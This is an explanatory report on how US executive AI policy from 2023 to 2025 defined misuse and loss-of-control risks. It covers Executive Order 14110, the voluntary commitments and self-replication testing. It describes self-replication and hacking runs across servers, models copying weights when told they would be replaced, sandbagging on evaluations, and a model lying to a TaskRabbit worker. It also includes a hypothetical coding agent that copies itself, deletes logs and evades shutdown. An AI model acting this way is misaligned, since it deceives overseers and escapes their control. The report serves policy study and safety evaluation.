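# Misuse-centred risk definitions in US executive AI policy, 2023 to 2025

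## Misuse, accidents and loss of control, and the tools of US executive policy

US executive AI policy consists of the orders, memoranda, agency rules, agreements and guidance that presidents and their departments have used to deal with artificial intelligence without new legislation from Congress. Between July 2023 and December 2025, officials under Joe Biden and then Donald Trump described the gravest dangers of advanced AI mainly as things people might do with it, above all building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacking computer systems. Some of their policy documents also cover the danger that an AI system might act against the intentions of the people running it. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), includes both kinds of danger in a single definition, whose examples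 include weapons, cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight".

### Four kinds of trouble

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that reads and writes the company's code, runs commands on its servers and can reach the internet. An employee instructs the agent to break into a rival's customer database, and it does. This is misuse, harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Later, an engineer asks the same agent to delete some old test files. The agent mistakes the live customer database for a test copy and deletes it. This is an accident, because nobody intended the harm and the agent was doing its assigned task, but badly.

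Now suppose an engineer asks the agent to speed up a slow program overnight, but a scheduled shutdown would interrupt the work. The agent rents a server on the company's account, copies itself there and deletes the log entries that recorded the transfer. This is autonomous misbehaviour, meaning harmful conduct that no user or operator asked for, such as deceiving overseers or making unauthorised copies. By morning the copy has opened accounts with other cloud providers and started more copies of itself, so whenever the engineers shut one down, another carries on. This is loss of control, because the engineers can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

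Loss of control is an outcome that can have more than one cause. The employee with the grudge could have ordered the agent to spread and hide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel that includes nominees from over 30 countries, covers this case, in which somebody designs or instructs a system to undermine human control. The report describes misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, as a more common concern. In one laboratory example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go to that place rather than to collect the coin. Experts disagree widely about whether such mismatches could ever lead to a severe loss of control. Some think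 it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously.

Accidents are harder to distinguish from autonomous misbehaviour than the invented example suggests. The coding agent's deletion of its log entries was an accident if it took them for clutter, but misbehaviour if it deleted them because they would have led someone to halt the job. The empty log looks the same either way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies such cases by whether the system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. By its own account, the paper defines knowing very broadly, including even an "instinctive" bias left by training. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which the paper uses to mean a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) The paper also warns that the categories overlap. For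 example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

They sorted the risks this way because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users, limits who gets access and guards the weights against theft. To address misalignment, it tries to supervise training better and, in case that fails, restricts the AI system's permissions and monitors it constantly, as it would an untrusted insider. Some tools serve both purposes, but many do not. For example, checking customers' identities does not stop an agent from copying itself while working for a legitimate customer.

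### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do when asked, and a propensity is something it tends to do unasked. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. To test the coding agent's capability for self-replication, an evaluator tells it to copy itself to another machine and records whether it succeeds. To test its propensity, the evaluator gives it an ordinary programming job, leaves it the means to copy itself, and records how often it does so. An agent might succeed every time in the first test and never copy itself in the second, while a less capable agent might repeatedly try and fail to copy itself without being asked.

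Ability and tendency also need different formulas. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success always rises with ability. It is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steeply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, pointed out that a tendency can do damage by being too weak or too strong. If a system can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but an over-cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance. Their model therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiplies two curves, P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where A scales the peak to 1 and θ is now the strength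 of the tendency.

The researchers tested this on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The result supports the distinction in general, though the four tendencies tested (favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company and answering beyond one's knowledge) are very different from evading oversight. The measuring tools are also still rough. When Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, they had a language model judge which range of each tendency would produce the right answer to a question. The model's range matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of questions, and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

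The distinction matters for policy because a person who misuses an AI system supplies the intent. If the system cannot help design a weapon, the evaluator needs to do little further testing for that risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses capability tests this way, to decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse at all. In autonomous misbehaviour, nobody supplies the intent, so finding that an agent can copy itself does not show whether it will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that a severe loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment that offers the opportunity. In the invented case, the company provided that opportunity when it gave the agent network access and a way to pay for servers.

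Both kinds of test can give misleading results. The same experts report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that some scored lower on capability tests after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation, the results make its propensities look safer than they are.

### What a president can do without Congress

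An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually addressed to the heads of departments. Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a study for Congress, that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Biden relied on delegated power for the most demanding part of Executive Order 14110, its testing and reporting duties. The law firm Covington traced these duties to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and most probably to a section that lets the president gather information for studies of the industrial base. A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

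A president can also undo a predecessor's executive order by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy, on notices telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union, through four presidents: George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001 and Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

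Presidents use national security memoranda to communicate decisions to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and diplomacy. Each administration gives them a new name, and many stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The law generally requires executive orders, but not these memoranda, to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Both have the same legal effect. In a 2000 opinion quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013), the Justice Department found "no substantive difference" between the two.

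A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum as quickly as an executive order, but it stays in force until then. Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). It remained in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term, until section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it.

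Agency rules are slower to make and to undo. A department acting under an existing law publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule, which can bind private companies and usually takes effect at least 30 days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?* explains that repealing a rule requires the same procedure. Unfinished rules lack this protection, and Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all had agencies hold back pending rules within days of taking office. Congress can undo even a finished rule faster. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule lapses, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same".

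Voluntary agreements need no legal authority, because a company is free to refuse. A new administration that loses interest can let one lapse. A June 2026 order invites developers to show the government certain models before release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those models go unexamined if major developers decline. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they provided no public account of the tests and left out other leading developers.

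Guidance is advice on good practice. By itself it binds nobody outside government, but it can gain force when a binding text refers to it. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to report the results of red-teaming (structured testing for an AI system's flaws and dangerous abilities) carried out under federal guidance. Guidance memoranda from the president's budget office are binding within the government because they instruct federal agencies. A new president can have agencies withdraw discretionary guidance immediately, as the Congressional Research Service noted in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*.

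### The bodies involved

- The White House issues orders and memoranda; its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry out policy in their own operations.
- The Department of Commerce handles most dealings with AI developers, through two of its agencies.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce, administers export controls and collects information from industry for national defence.
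- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance and does not regulate; it houses the AI Safety Institute, since June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear stockpile, and so has the expertise to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.
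- The Department of Homeland Security helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, partly through its cybersecurity agency.
- The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, oversees the armed forces and includes the National Security Agency.

### Timeline

- July 2023: leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
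- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.
- March 2024: OMB memorandum M-24-10, on federal agencies' use of AI.
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea.
- July 2024: NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1).
- July 2024: first public draft of NIST's guidance on managing misuse (NIST AI 800-1).
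- September 2024: proposed reporting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- October 2024: NSM-25, on AI in national security.
- January 2025: second public draft of NIST AI 800-1.
- 20 January 2025: Executive Order 14148, rescinding Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris, France.
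- April 2025: OMB memorandum M-25-21, replacing M-24-10.
- July 2025: "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".
- 11 December 2025: Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- 5 June 2026: NSPM-11, replacing NSM-25.

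## Self-replication in the July 2023 voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on advanced AI. They promised, for example, to protect the weights of unreleased models and to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. The commitment at the head of the list concerns red-teaming, and it includes self-replication, which means an AI system making and running working copies of itself. Under the text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies would have their own staff and independent experts test every major public release of a model within scope, with "significant attention" to five areas:

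- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or use;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical equipment that it could control;
- "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'";
- harm to society, for example through biased or discriminatory outputs.

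The wording on weapons and cyberattacks is mostly about helping people do harm, while the wording on self-replication does not mention a person, so that item is relevant to both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour. But it covers only a model's capability to self-replicate, not its propensity to do so. It also sets no threshold for an acceptable result, so a company that found its model could copy itself would not have to delay the release.

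The White House's announcement left out the commitments' item on self-replication. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet released the same day, names biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects" as the risks that testing guards against. The preface to the commitments lists much the same three risks, and the White House reused the fact sheet's sentence when more companies joined in September. By contrast, *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, a statement of support from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, lists "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on".

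### Which models, which companies and for how long

The July text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It therefore exempts models that were already on the market and any later model weaker than GPT-4. The red-teaming promise also covers only public releases, so it excludes a model that a company uses only internally, although such a model might run on the same servers that hold its weights.

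In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compares each new model with the company's own most advanced one and so also covers companies well behind the leaders. The revised text keeps self-replication on the list, but companies need to consider the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company that makes image generators could reasonably skip self-replication.

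Both versions are meant to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Trump's rescission of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not end them, because they are the companies' own promises and do not depend on the order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody had undone the commitments, and counted Apple, which joined in July 2024, as a sixteenth signatory. The June 2026 order invites developers to show models to the government before release but does not require it, so it does not obviously end the commitments either. The text does not specify whether a state law would end them.

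Executive Order 14110 also included self-replication in its interim test list in October 2023, and governments named autonomous replication in a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### Where the item came from

The White House text gives no reason for including self-replication, but two of the seven companies had already let outsiders test for it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the tests done on it. In it, OpenAI said it had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to several versions of the model to assess risks from power-seeking. The concern was that gaining resources and influence might help a system achieve almost any goal. ARC examined one form of this, whether the model could replicate and acquire resources on its own.

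ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and said ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further on the task) before anyone could judge reliably. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, is now a separate organisation called METR. The team's post of 17 March 2023, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, covers Anthropic's Claude as well as GPT-4.

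The timing and wording suggest that the White House item derives from these tests, though no published text confirms this. If it does, the commitment omits the concern that led OpenAI to commission the test, which was what a system might do for its own ends. The commitment mentions only what a model is able to do.

### What a replication test measures

In December 2023, METR researchers gave a fuller account of self-replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money (by freelance work or cybercrime, for instance), turn the money into computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. They left out stealing the weights from the developer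 so that the threshold would still be useful if someone else had already leaked or stolen them.

They cared about self-replication because it makes every other danger harder to estimate. Once a system can multiply outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, including buying more computing power and training more capable successors. Even fairly simple crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

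Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, using programs that let the models run commands and, for three of the agents, browse the web and delegate work. Each agent tried twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and the harder ones included setting up another language model on a rented server and tricking a consenting student into giving up a university password. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. While trying to trick the student, one agent researched the wrong person with the same name. The researchers concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild, but that the results could not rule this out for the next generation of models.

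The agents also refused some instructions. In the password task, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Each time, a human overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, and let the model continue. This is reasonable in a capability test, because someone who stole a model could train it not to refuse. However, it discards the evidence that refusals provide about the model's propensities.

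### Testing the parts separately

Most evaluators have since split replication into stages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did so in RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, copying out the model's weights, getting the copy to run on new machines, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the rest.

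These scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (pass@10), which can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts at a task scores just over 50%. To replicate, a system would also have to complete every stage in turn. With a 50% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

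RepliBench never joined its stages into one run. Other researchers still work this way. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), for example, estimates the ability to self-replicate by combining success rates on tasks such as finding the weights and copying files between machines. This is safer and cheaper than a full run, but it can miss failures that occur between stages.

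### Complete runs in 2026

Air and colleagues, working at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each agent to break into a server, copy a language model and the software it needed onto it, and start the model there. The servers were easy targets, with a single flaw each and no defences. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI improved quickly:

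| Model | Released | Runs without refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in about 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download. Their runs show that they could install a model on a server they had broken into, but not that they could escape by copying their own weights.

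Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of runs without a refusal, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. A score for hacking alone would have overstated Qwen3.5-122B's ability to replicate, because it gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs without a refusal, but the helper it assigned to the copying found the model's files in only 26%.

In another demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

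Three months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities robustly, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Air and colleagues have now shown agents completing the sequence more than once in a row. They have not shown this against defended systems or over long periods, and none of their agents had to earn money or rent a server. The newest Claude and GPT models they tested date from early 2026, so the results do not cover later releases.

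### Copying without being asked

In all of these runs a person told the agent to replicate, so Air and colleagues measured only whether it was capable of doing so. Their results justify concern about people who release self-spreading agents on purpose, but they do not show whether an agent would spread on its own initiative.

The evidence on whether models will try to copy themselves is thinner. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which more than half of the tested models attempted to copy themselves when given control of a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps cutting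 back the services an agent has deployed. All three create a situation in which copying is useful to the model. They can show that a model will sometimes copy itself under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the quality of the evidence in 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers separately rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. The review was published in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so its verdict on capability is out of date because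 it misses the jump in Palisade's results.

Its point about realism still holds. None of the 19 studies achieved high external validity, so none gave good grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never reach that standard when testing for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would release a spreading system onto networks that other people depend on.

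### The category in company safety frameworks

The 2023 commitments attach no consequence to a positive test. Companies set their own consequences in their safety frameworks, which list abilities that would require stricter safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0 (2024) turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and that version 3.0 (2026) removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

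OpenAI made a similar change in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. It moved replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and introduced levels for deceptive alignment, which concern a model's ability to secretly undermine human control.

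This was still the case at Anthropic and OpenAI when Air and colleagues published in May 2026. The two companies had thus downgraded the category during a period when their models went from almost never completing the Palisade test to completing it often. The downgrade does not mean they stopped testing. Other thresholds might catch a dangerous system, and a model that can install software on an undefended server is some way from one that could survive on the internet while people searched for it. But replication no longer triggers the safeguards it once did at Anthropic, and the White House commitment does not replace those safeguards, because companies agreed only to give replication attention during red-teaming.

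### Whether the companies kept the promise

Wang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own published documents. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

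Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), while Apple, which had joined the commitments only months before, scored lowest with 13.3%. The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, which affects whether a model could copy itself to outside systems. The study's abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference matches the effect of including Palantir, which received full marks by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models.

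The study does not score self-replication separately. A single indicator covers all five priority areas, and a company passes only if its red-teaming addresses every one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. For OpenAI, Wang and colleagues relied on the o1 system card, which they judged to cover all five areas. Their justification for Anthropic mentions national security, CBRN weapons and "trust and safety", but not replication. Under a different indicator, however, they record that Anthropic published results of autonomous replication tests for Claude 3.5.

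Amazon and Meta failed because the researchers found no evidence of testing for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. Microsoft failed because its red-teaming framework did not include model autonomy and self-replication. Google failed only because of tool use, and Nvidia because of gaps in areas such as weapons and cyber capabilities. The study therefore shows that at least three of the seven original signatories had no visible programme of replication testing, but its results cannot be used to rank the companies on such testing.

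Wang and colleagues caution that a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence, since in their reading only the commitment on public reporting requires publication. That caution is less persuasive for red-teaming, because the commitment that lists self-replication also requires the companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures in public reports. The study scored companies that joined in September 2023 against the stricter July wording, which lacks the later qualification about relevance. Adobe therefore received a zero for coverage of a list that includes self-replication, although its flagship model generates images.

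## The three risks named in Executive Order 14110 and the work assigned to each

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the voluntary commitments, Biden issued Executive Order 14110. Section 3(k) includes dangerous abilities in its legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an older term for technology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The order's reporting duty and several of its instructions to federal agencies depend on this definition.

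### The definition, clause by clause

The definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) starts with four technical conditions. The model must be trained on broad data. It "generally" uses self-supervision, which means it learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of raw data rather than from examples that people have labelled. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights, and it works across a wide range of contexts.

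The last condition leaves out specialised systems, even dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The order deals with some specialised systems separately, by setting a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

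Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the minimum size in *On the Executive Order* (2023), a close reading written soon after the signing. He took the minimum to mean 20 billion parameters and expected that a 13-billion-parameter model might one day be dangerous enough to include. Small models have since become more capable. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself through four countries in Palisade's 2026 demonstration, has about 27 billion parameters, so it would have exceeded a 20-billion minimum, but not by much.

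A model that meets the technical conditions is dual-use if it performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a task might do so:

- by making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target, through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
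- by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", where this happens "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so the three risks are examples, not requirements. Self-replication is not on the list, but a model that could spread across the internet would still qualify if that ability posed a serious enough risk.

The phrase "could be easily modified" extends the order's definition to models that look harmless on release. In annotations on the order for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Paul Scharre (2023) explained that the drafters needed the phrase because training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying one afterwards may cost only a few hundred. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with access to a model can cheaply train the refusals away. The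 order does not specify how cheap or quick a change must be to count as easy.

A sentence after the list keeps a model within the definition even if its developer has added technical safeguards to "prevent users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". Without that sentence, a company might have argued that a chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents does not perform well at answering them.

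The order's definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. A model that could expertly deceive its overseers when told to could meet the definition even if it never deceived them otherwise. The definition also leaves open who judges whether a risk is serious. Covington found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified, and advised companies to seek guidance.

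### Who does the evading

The third example does not identify who escapes human control. It could be a person, such as a bank trader who might use a model to fabricate records that hide losses from the bank's compliance staff, which would be misuse. It could also be the model. In the earlier invented case, the coding agent copied itself to a rented server and deleted the logs, evading its engineers' oversight through obfuscation. Nobody had asked it to do this, so it was autonomous misbehaviour.

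Some of the wording better fits the case of the trader. The other two examples describe help that a model gives to people, whether non-experts seeking weapons or attackers trying to break into computers. "Permitting" fits that pattern, since people normally permit someone else to do something. The sentence on safeguards is also about users. It is hard to apply to a model that escapes by itself, because the relevant safeguards would then be limits on the model's permissions and monitoring of its actions, which restrain the model rather than its users.

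But if the evader is a person, the word "human" is redundant. The trader's supervisors are obviously human, so a drafter worried about the trader would more naturally have written "evasion of detection" or "evasion of law enforcement". "Human control" makes more sense if the evader is a machine. The order uses the phrase "human oversight" in one other place, where it also refers to people overseeing AI. That passage tells the health department to plan for human oversight of how AI-generated output is applied in healthcare.

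"Permitting" also has a simple grammatical explanation. In the full sentence, the risk comes from a task, or from a model's performance at it. Neither can evade control, only permit its evasion, so the drafters would have needed a verb like "permitting" even if they were thinking only of evasion by the model.

On balance the wording better fits an escaping model, but it is broad enough to cover both cases and mixtures of the two. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) describes a test in which an early version of GPT-4 had to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight. The model came up with this lie while pursuing a goal that humans had set.

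### Where the wording came from and how people read it

The order does not define "human control", "deception" or "obfuscation". The best clue to what the drafters meant is an almost identical phrase in a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The paper, whose 24 authors came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, listed four examples of dangerous capabilities. One was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Two others concerned offensive cyber capabilities and non-experts making biological or chemical weapons. Only the fourth, disinformation that is highly persuasive and individually tailored, has no counterpart in the order.

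A footnote in the paper explains the evasion item by saying that future systems could be extremely hard to control if they developed both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users. The paper says it is unclear whether models will develop this way, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. The concern was therefore a model acting for itself. The order cites no sources, so the resemblance does not prove that its drafters borrowed the phrase, but nine words in nearly the same sequence are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the drafters did borrow it, there is a considerably stronger case that the order also meant a model escaping human control on its own.

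The paper also warned that its definition was not precise enough for regulation. The order added a minimum number of parameters, and computing thresholds for the reporting duty, but kept the vaguest part of the definition, the idea of a sufficiently dangerous ability.

The White House had also received advice that treated deception as something people do. In July 2023, Fist and two CNAS colleagues wrote to its science office about three areas of national security risk: dual-use science, cyber operations and "deception/persuasion operations". They used the last term mostly for propaganda and manipulation by governments and other groups. The order's first two examples resemble theirs, but its third is about escaping control and does not mention propaganda or persuasion.

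Two early commentators interpreted the third risk as evasion by the AI system itself. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* (2023), a newsletter article published the day after the signing, described it as AI systems escaping human control by deceiving people. The law firm WSGR, in an alert to clients on 2 November, described it as a model "learning to deceive humans in order to evade their control". Neither discussed the possibility of a person using a model to evade oversight.

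Other commentators did not specify who would be evading control. Scharre noted only that all three risks were "somewhat speculative", though the best models at the time had shown early signs of the relevant abilities. The Belfer Center's *Action on AI* (2023), by Janet Egan and Diletta Milana, described the order's security provisions as strongly focused on cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and paraphrased all three examples. Covington's summary quoted the definition but omitted the examples, including the one about evading control.

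### Unwanted behaviour in the definition of red-teaming

The order's definition of red-teaming is less ambiguous. Section 3(d) lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", and risks from misuse among the things testers might find. A tester who discovered that an agent had deleted its own logs would therefore be red-teaming, whether or not anyone had told the agent to delete them.

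The phrase covers accidents and autonomous misbehaviour without distinguishing them. It also allowed NIST to include both in the red-teaming guidelines it had 270 days to write. Section 2 of the order similarly set out a general principle that testing should help ensure that AI systems "function as intended" as well as resist misuse.

Biden gave narrower examples when he turned to what agencies should measure. In section 4.1, he told NIST to start an initiative on evaluating potentially harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". Mowshowitz concluded that the section's emphasis was entirely on misuse. That fairly describes the examples, but "such as" again leaves room for others, and the order's wording does not require that a person be responsible for the harm.

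Mowshowitz also criticised the order's general definition of AI, which comes from an existing statute. It describes a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", so it might not cover one that generates its own. This gap is probably harmless for most cases of autonomous misbehaviour. The hypothetical coding agent, for example, copied itself while trying to speed up a program, an objective an engineer had given it. The gap would matter for a system whose goals no longer had any connection with what people had asked for, since its operator could argue that the definition did not apply.

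### Fifteen tasks on weapons and cyberattacks

Section 4 contains most of the order's safety and security work. In the table, each distinct product counts as one task, and a follow-up report counts as part of the project it describes. The table omits tasks on AI risks in general, such as labelling synthetic images. Deadlines run from the date of the order unless the table gives another starting point.

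| Risk | Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Tools and facilities for evaluating models | Energy | 270 days |
| CBRN | Evaluation of how people could misuse AI, with a report to the president | Homeland Security | 180 days |
| CBRN | Contract for a biosecurity study | Defense | 120 days |
| CBRN | Framework for screening DNA orders | White House science office | 180 days |
| CBRN | Work with industry on technical specifications for screening | Commerce, through NIST | Start within 180 days |
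| CBRN | Requirement that funded researchers buy from suppliers following the framework | Agencies funding life sciences | 180 days after the framework |
| CBRN | Stress tests of screening | Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework |
| CBRN | Security review of the government's data | All agencies | 180 days after the guidelines below |
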